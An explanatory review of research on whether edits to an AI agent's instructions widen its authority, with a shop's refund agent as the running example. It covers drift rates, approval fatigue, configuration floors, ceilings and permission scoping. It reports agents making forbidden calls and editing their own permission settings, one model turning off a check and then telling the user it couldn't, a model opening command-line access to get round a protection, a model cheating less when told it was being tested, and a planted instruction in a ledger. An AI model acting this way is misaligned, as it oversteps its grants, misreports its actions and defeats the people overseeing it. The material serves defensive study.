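The drift rates are much higher than a shop should expect in everyday use, because Cao and colleagues selected tasks likely to draw forbidden calls from agents. Two models each attempted every draft task four times. A draft task passed automatically only if at least two of the eight attempts included a forbidden call and at least one made all the calls needed for the job. About half of the tasks still failed this check after three rounds and went to a human reviewer.

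| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 47% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% | 45% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81% | 25% | 62% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 83% | 32% | 55% |
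| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 12% | 34% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted most, usually by collecting more data than they needed. Drifting was generally avoidable, since at least one run completed the task without it in 86% of the tasks analyzed. But a human who audited 20 of the tasks found that only 14 had a sound authorized path, and only 12 passed all five quality checks. Anyone who reuses these tasks should first confirm that an agent can finish them within the rules.

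A low drift rate can mean that the agent isn't getting much done, as with Llama-4-Maverick. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B in a harness that separates planning from execution, drift fell from 61% to 8%, but the model's completion rate in runs without drift also fell, from 94% to 23%. The shop should record whether the agent finishes each task. Otherwise, an edit that breaks the agent would look like one that successfully narrowed the agent's authority.

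### How many runs are enough

Suppose the staff run the new version 300 times and see no misdirected email. If each run independently has a probability *p* of misdirecting an email, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the staff can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on *p*.

For a shop with 10,000 requests a day, a 1% error rate would mean 100 misdirected emails a day. The staff would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one a day.

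The staff can get a much tighter bound by choosing requests that the edit might affect. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily requests come from someone other than the buyer. If the staff test only requests of this kind, 300 clean runs put the bound at 1% of those 100, or about one misdirected email a day. These runs don't test the other 9,900 requests, so the staff should also run some of those to look for side effects.

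Comparing two versions takes more runs when both rates are low. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates before and after the edit. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal, each version needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 1% rate of misdirected emails from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs per version. At 10,000 requests a day, that difference would mean another 100 misdirected emails daily. But if the agent wrote to the person asking in 10% of gift requests before edit E and 50% afterwards, about 20 runs per version would probably reveal the change. A small test can therefore show that the agent has switched to the other reading, but it can't measure a small increase in occasional mistakes.

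*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, reports a decline only if the difference is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size. The minimum avoids alarms over trivial changes in performance, but it is risky when testing for expanded authority. If the shop set it at one percentage point, an edit that raised the share of emails sent to the wrong people from zero to 0.5% would pass, even though that could mean 50 such emails a day.

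All these figures assume independent runs, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. If the staff ran 30 requests ten times each and each request gave the same result all ten times, they would have only 30 independent observations. With no violations, the upper bound would be 9.5% rather than 1%.

Benchmark results suggest that repeated runs of the same task are not independent. For the three models that drifted most in Cao and colleagues' tests, a task that led to drift at least once did so in about 85% of its runs. AuthorizationBench compared tasks in which the unauthorized action did direct harm with matched tasks in which it didn't. The evidence of a difference looks strong if all 2,184 matched runs are treated as independent (*p* = 0.002), but not if each of the 91 pairs of tasks is counted once (*p* = 0.12).

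New requests are therefore usually more useful than repeats, but a few repeats help show how reliable the agent is. When the researchers ran 30 tasks three times in each of their 24 set-ups, agents completed the task within their authorization in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases.

### What revisions to real skills changed

Few studies have compared agents before and after edits people made in their work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, rebuilt the histories of 3,159 revised skills and compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 whose text differed. In 55% of these, developers had added or deleted a constraint, a conditional rule or a numbered step. In another 19%, they had changed examples or code but no rule or procedure, and in 14% they had changed only prose.

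Developers also changed other parts of the agent's configuration in 23.0% of the commits that revised a skill, compared with 18.5% of other commits of similar size in the same projects. A test of the new text with the old configuration could miss an effect that depends on both changes.

To measure the effect of the revisions, Wang and colleagues selected newly added rules that named a particular command, file or identifier. For each rule, a model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. When 16 open models answered these requests without tools, they followed the rules 41 percentage points more often with the new version of the skill than with the old one.

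An answer that names the right command doesn't show that an agent would run it, so the researchers also gave 80 tasks to agents that could act in a sandbox. All four took the required action more often with the new version:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

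The quality of the work improved less. People who didn't know which version the agent had used judged the final result correct 10 points more often, averaged over three of the agents. The average gain in required actions fell from 23 points to 12 when the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, so the shop should load its text in the test the same way as in normal use.

Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points on the eight models tested. In a small exploratory comparison, the drop seemed to depend on why the rule was deleted. It was 12 points when the rule was a duplicate and 58 when another rule had replaced it. Revising only prose or examples changed compliance with the remaining rules by less than 2 points. That is reassuring about real tidying, but it doesn't cover edit E, which only looks like tidying.

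Adding a rule also made models use the command or file it named 2 to 6 points more often on requests where the rule was irrelevant. This is a reason for the shop to test a new rule such as "refund lost orders without a return" on orders that did arrive.

When a revision changes several lines at once, the staff can test the changes separately, as the study did. Adding only the new rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of the full revision's effect, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

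These results are about following rules and can't show how often edits expand authority. The researchers graded answers by looking for exact text, which works poorly for prohibitions, conditional rules and limits on permissions, so the study under-represents all three. The shop can't use the study to estimate how often an agent would pay $300 after an edit removed the instruction to ask a supervisor. But the study shows that a single line can change an agent's actions enough for a test to detect.

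### What a clean test can miss

If the new version repeatedly takes an unauthorized action that the old one avoids on the same requests, the staff have good evidence of an expansion. But no number of clean runs can show that there isn't one. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the wording that triggers a violation. A test of 2,300 ordinary requests has only about a 20% chance of including such a request, but the shop would receive one about once a day.

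Some customers will also try different wordings to talk the agent into a larger refund. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate in a sample of ordinary requests doesn't account for these repeated attempts. Short tests will also miss delayed effects, such as a planted memory that leads to a fraudulent refund six weeks later. AuthorizationBench, for example, limits each run to 35 turns.

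A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would with real customers. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark.

A good test result can become outdated when the provider updates the model. Wang and colleagues found that added rules had similar effects on older and newer generations of models, so a large effect may well survive an update. There is less reason to expect a rare violation to stay equally rare. Changes smaller than a model update can also matter. In AuthorizationBench, raising the reasoning effort alone increased Claude Sonnet 5's rate of unauthorized behaviour from 16.2% to 19.6%.

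*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying document collection changes. The gift request belongs in the shop's set. Even if the agent writes only to the buyer after edit E, a later model might take "the customer" to mean someone else, even if the prompt stays the same.

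## Approval rules and limits outside the agent's instructions

Reading and testing can leave the shop's staff unsure whether an edit expands the agent's authority. After a clean test of edit E, for example, they still couldn't rule out a rare request that leads the agent to email the wrong person. They need a rule for handling such edits, and there are four plausible ones:

- Review every edit.
- Review every edit that nobody has shown to be a narrowing.
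- Protect a fixed list of settings and let everything else change.
- Enforce a ceiling outside the text and let the text change freely beneath it.

Here, a review means that a person who can refuse the edit examines it before it takes effect. The rules differ in which expansions of authority they miss and how often they require a review.

### Reviewing every edit

If staff review every edit, a person sees every expansion, but people tend to approve more and look less closely as reviews pile up. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the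 same months.

The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues think habit is more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers who found fewer faults would also have had less to comment on.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more direct evidence from a coding study in which researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

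Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its checker. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and the commands were easy to recognise as dangerous. Claude Code's checker did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests, where most of the out-of-scope actions broke unwritten rules.

What an approval request shows the user also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorizes whatever code the script contains. Someone reviewing an edit to an agent's instructions has the same difficulty if they see only the changed words.

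Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An edit to standing instructions is more like a plan than a permission prompt, because it comes up less often and affects many later actions. Reviewing every edit might therefore work for a team that changes its prompt twice a month, but it would work badly for an agent that rewrites its own instructions several times a day.

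### Reviewing edits that nobody has shown to be narrowings

The second rule saves time when a program can identify which changes narrow the agent's authority. With Progent's formal rules, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. SchemaCaps without labels made about a third as many approval requests as pinning each tool's whole definition did.

A solver can prove that one rule is narrower than another only if both are formal, so for instructions written in prose, the second rule is almost the same as the first. Under a strict version of the rule, even a spelling correction would need a review.

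The staff could accept weaker evidence and skip the review if neither two independent readers nor a test finds a newly allowed action. They would then overlook any expansion that both the readers and the test missed.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares other ways to decide when an approval should lapse. If an approval is tied to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state, any change ends it, including many harmless ones. Tying it to the agent's list of tools causes fewer interruptions but misses changes to the instructions.

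### Protecting a fixed list of settings

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested the third rule on agents that can edit their own configuration. Their software, Dispach, describes each agent in a single file and gives the agent a tool, `config_set`, that changes a setting and saves the file without asking the user to confirm. In one incident, a user asked an agent to create a file. The agent wasn't allowed to write to the user's home directory, so it added that directory to its own list of permitted locations and then created the file.

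Hossain and Mahmud divide settings into three kinds. Capability settings determine what the agent can do, such as which tools it can use. (Hardy uses "capability" in a different sense.) Scope settings determine where the agent may act and who can reach it. Gate settings control the checks on its actions. The agent may change its capability settings but not its scope or gate settings.

A check inside `config_set`, which they call a floor, enforces this rule for six settings:

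| Setting | What it controls | Kind | Values the floor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `writeRoots` | Directories where the agent may write | Scope | All |
| `allowFrom` | Who may send the agent messages | Scope | All |
| `server.host` | The network address where the agent accepts requests | Scope | All |
| `server.tokenEnv` | Which environment variable holds the token that authenticates callers | Scope | All |
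| `tools.policy.deny` | Commands the agent may not run | Gate | All |
| `tools.untrusted.onMutate` | Whether the agent may change things after reading untrusted content | Gate | Only `allow`, which turns the check off |

The researchers wrote 18 requests, each giving the agent permission to change its settings. Six described a goal, such as calling the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, without naming a setting. The shortest way to reach each of these goals was to change a protected setting. Another six asked directly for a change to a protected setting. The last six were controls that asked for permitted changes.

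Before any model ran, a program confirmed that each protected setting could be changed when the floor was off. Otherwise, a model could have seemed restrained when the change was impossible. For each request, the researchers recorded separately whether the model tried to change a protected setting and whether the change reached the file. They determined both from the tool call and the file because a model's own account can be wrong. In one run, the model turned off a check and then told the user it couldn't turn it off.

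The researchers tested the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with no protection, with three different prohibitions in the system prompt, and with the floor. They tested the floor once with tool descriptions that didn't mention it and once with Dispach's usual descriptions, which name the protected settings.

| Protection | Goal requests: tried | Goal requests: saved | Direct requests: tried | Direct requests: saved |
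|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Floor, neutral descriptions | 3 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Floor, normal descriptions | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 25 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

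Without protection, the model widened its own limits on 25 of 72 requests. In five of the six runs of the wifi request, it made itself reachable from the local network. In these cases, changing the limit was the shortest way to do what the user had asked, so the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

Each prompt worked only on requests worded like it. The prompt that named the settings stopped every direct request but didn't help with requests that described goals. For example, if the shop wrote "never change `refund_limit`" in its prompt, the agent might still change it when someone asked for help getting a customer's $300 refund through. The prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped every goal request but none of the direct ones that the model would otherwise have carried out. Using both prompts reduced the saved changes to 4 of 36, compared with 12 of 36 without protection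 in the same run.

Hossain and Mahmud also tested a small Llama model. Across both models, there were 167 requests for protected changes with the floor in place. The models attempted a change 65 times, and the floor blocked every attempt. The floor's code guarantees that result, but the 65 attempts show that the floor was needed. GPT-5.6 Luna made permitted changes about as often with the floor (22 of 35) as without it (21 of 36). In a small trial with two Claude models, the agents saved protected changes on 13 of 22 requests without the floor and on none of 24 with it.

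Each type of request had only six wordings, so repeated runs add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. A defect in Dispach also put the user's message in the wrong place after the first model call of each turn, which could have affected some counts. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The difference between the two prompts is more convincing, because the effects prompt failed on direct requests in both of its runs.

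The floor refuses every new value for five of the settings because `config_set` can't always determine whether a new value widens or narrows a limit. Whether a new network address exposes the agent to more machines depends on the network, and a variable's name doesn't show what token it holds. A new list of forbidden commands could drop a restriction that someone else had added. The disadvantage is that the agent can't tighten these limits either. The shop could let the agent lower `refund_limit`, since a program can easily compare the old and new numbers.

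The floor also blocks changes that the owner requests in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger. If an agent could change who may message it, someone could send it a message persuading it to make that change. An owner who wants to change a protected setting has to edit the file directly.

The guarantee covers only changes made through `config_set`. An agent with command-line access can rewrite the file directly, and the floor lets the agent turn on that access because it is a capability setting. In one follow-up test, a user insisted that the agent stop being denied, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened a route to the command line in all five valid runs. Anyone who relies on the floor therefore has to keep the agent from getting command-line access.

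A fixed list can also be incomplete. Hossain and Mahmud have since expanded theirs from six settings to nine categories, adding limits on what the agent may read and which skills may run code. Some omissions are deliberate. Turning on a new tool expands an agent's authority, but the floor allows it so that the agent can adapt without interrupting anyone.

The shop could apply the same rule to its staff by requiring a second person to approve changes to listed settings. This would cause few interruptions, but it wouldn't catch edits B and E, which change only prose.

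### Enforcing a ceiling outside the text

The payment service's $500 cap is a simple ceiling, because no edit to the prompt can raise it.

Zhang and Zhang describe a more general version. When a user authorizes an agent, the grant includes a fixed set of effects, *B*. The agent may later propose a different set, *P*proposed, perhaps because it has a new tool or has done well so far. A monitor outside the agent then allows only what lies in both sets:

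*P*active = *P*proposed ∩ *B*

Good performance can justify using more of *B*, but only a new grant from the user can enlarge it. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under this rule, every protected effect stays within a ceiling that a user has set. Their proof assumes that the monitor checks every relevant action and never underestimates its effects, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that any authority the agent delegates also stays within a ceiling. The proof doesn't show that an action within the ceiling is what the user wanted.

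Cloudflare, a network and security company, has proposed a way to do this for each task. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock) describes a template that someone writes once for each kind of task. A template for checking accounts might let an agent read three tables and post to one channel. When someone starts a task, the system allows only what the template, the agent service's permissions and that person's permissions all allow. This limit applies to all work on the task, including work by other agents.

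The system can lower the ceiling during the task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and is also allowed to contact the company's support desk. Before the agent sees the report, the system removes its access to the support desk. The agent then reads a planted note in one of the ledgers, which contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this, but the harness blocks it. The shop could similarly block free-text emails after its agent reads the staff's private notes.

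Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through a path the system doesn't control. He also considers it an unsolved problem how to handle agents that serve several people with different permissions.

Other designs also let the agent adapt within a fixed limit. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses why a task failed and expands only the part of its configuration that seems inadequate, such as its context or tools. The agent can request more permission, but it can't grant it or override outright prohibitions. *Exo* (2026) divides the harness into an editable layer, where the agent can rewrite its tools, model calls and context management, and a protected layer beneath it that the agent can't change.

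A ceiling interrupts people only when someone wants to raise it, but it takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability has to be configured. A ceiling also blocks useful work if it is too low and gives little protection if it is too high, and it does not catch any unwanted change that stays below it.

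To catch some of these, Zhang and Zhang also propose that each grant list the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's effects remain below the ceiling. The shop might let a grant stay in force after changes of tone but not after changes to who approves refunds. Someone would still have to decide which kind of change edit B was. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often their method would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

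### Whether prompt edits need a security review

Silverlock argues that "The prompt is not a perimeter" and, like Gertler and colleagues, holds that only controls outside the model, in the harness and the network, can enforce a boundary. He concludes that people should review changes to task templates, which set the agent's maximum permissions, but needn't treat a prompt edit as a change in permissions. Hossain and Mahmud's results support part of this argument, since even prompts written to protect certain settings failed when a request used different words.

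The main objection is that permissions are usually broader than the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a single set of permissions broad enough for every task will often exceed what any one task needs. It cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Babu found that successful agents could still complete their tasks after 56% of attempts to reduce one part of their configuration, though some of those attempts reduced things like context or computing resources rather than permissions.

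An agent can cause problems by going beyond its task without breaking any access rule. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too.

Wording affects which of its available privileges an agent uses. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed that 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks led agents to use more privileges than the task required, and found that the skills' natural-language instructions were the main source of this behaviour. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that small edits to tools' names and descriptions can change which tool a model picks.

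Supporters of enforcement can reply that the permissions should be narrower. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is now practical because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the task. For the shop, a system that read the order number could restrict emails to the buyer's address, which would make edit E much less risky.

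This reply has two limits. If software derives permissions from the wording of a task, editing that wording may change the permissions, so somebody should review the edit. Also, some decisions, such as whether a lamp is damaged, are hard to turn into permissions.

Silverlock is right that a prompt edit can't raise an enforced ceiling, and that the staff shouldn't rely on a prompt to prevent a disaster. But prompt edits can still need review, because a needless $300 refund costs the shop $300 even if it is below the ceiling. The more harm the agent could do without reaching the ceiling, the more closely the staff should review the wording.

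### When a review is worth the cost

A simple calculation can help the staff decide which edits to review. Let *q* be the chance that an edit causes an unwanted expansion, *L* the loss if nobody stops it, *d* the chance that a reviewer would stop it, and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an edit has a 2% chance of causing an unwanted expansion that would cost $5,000. A review takes $20 of someone's time and has a 60% chance of stopping the expansion. The expected saving is $60, so the review is worth doing. If the reviewer is tired and has only a 10% chance of noticing the problem, the expected saving falls to $10 and the review isn't worth its cost. If a cap on total refunds reduced the possible loss to $1,000, even the careful review would save only $12 on average, less than it costs.

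Too many reviews can also make each one less effective. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the staff make 200 edits a year, ten of which expand the agent's authority in unwanted ways. If they review all 200 and catch 20% of the expansions, they stop two. Now suppose a filter sends them only 40 edits, including eight of the ten expansions. If having time to read each edit lets them catch 60% of those eight, they stop about five.

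But reducing the number of approval requests doesn't always improve people's decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

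The advance rules settled little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them when asked. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. For instance, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help.

Software could also try to predict a person's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide which data an assistant could share with various tools. Their system used each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people to predict new ones with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, and fell to 66.9% when it had no earlier decisions from the person.

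A system can correctly predict what someone would allow and still make a bad decision. When participants thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, and a system trained on their choices could learn to do the same. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a lasting preference. One of their interviewees "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

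High accuracy can also be misleading. Since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a program that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time but never stop anything. The shop would find predictions more useful for deciding which edits to review first than for approving them, because it makes relatively few edits and a serious expansion may not resemble any that the staff have judged before.

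### The five edits under each rule

In the table, the protected list includes routes and tool schemas but none of the prompt's prose. The ceiling permits the refund agent's three tools with their current arguments, keeps the $500 cap, and applies to any other agent that works on the customer's request.

| Edit | Review every edit | Review unless shown to be a narrowing | Protect listed settings | Enforce a ceiling |
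|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) $100 becomes $300 | Review | Review, because a $200 refund is newly allowed | No review | No review, but each refund stays within $500 |
| (B) "Ask a supervisor" becomes "resolve requests promptly" | Review | Review, because one reading is an expansion | No review | No review, but each refund stays within $500 |
| (C) Billing disputes go to the accounts agent | Review | Review, because the customer can now reach the ledger | Review | No effect until someone raises the ceiling |
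| (D) `send_email` can attach a file | Review | Review, unless the old schema accepted undeclared arguments | Review | No effect until someone raises the ceiling |
| (E) "The customer named on the order" becomes "the customer" | Review | Review, because one reading adds a recipient | No review | No review, and the agent may email anyone |

The first two rules give almost the same results here because none of the five edits clearly narrows the agent's authority. They would differ if the staff lowered a limit stored in a typed field, since a program could approve that change without involving anyone.

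The protected list and the ceiling both miss edits A, B and E, because the limits those edits change exist only in the prompt. The staff could fix this by moving the limits into software. The payment service could require a supervisor's approval for any refund above $100, and the harness could allow emails only to the address on the order. Edits A and B would then no longer let a customer get $300 without a supervisor's approval, and edit E would no longer let the agent send the buyer's details to someone else's address. To raise the limit to $300, the staff would have to change the payment service's rule, and a second person could review that change.

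With those limits in place, the staff could edit most of the prompt with a much lighter review. They should still read changes to sentences about when a customer deserves a refund, because a careless edit there could cost the shop up to $100 each time the agent refunds an undamaged lamp.
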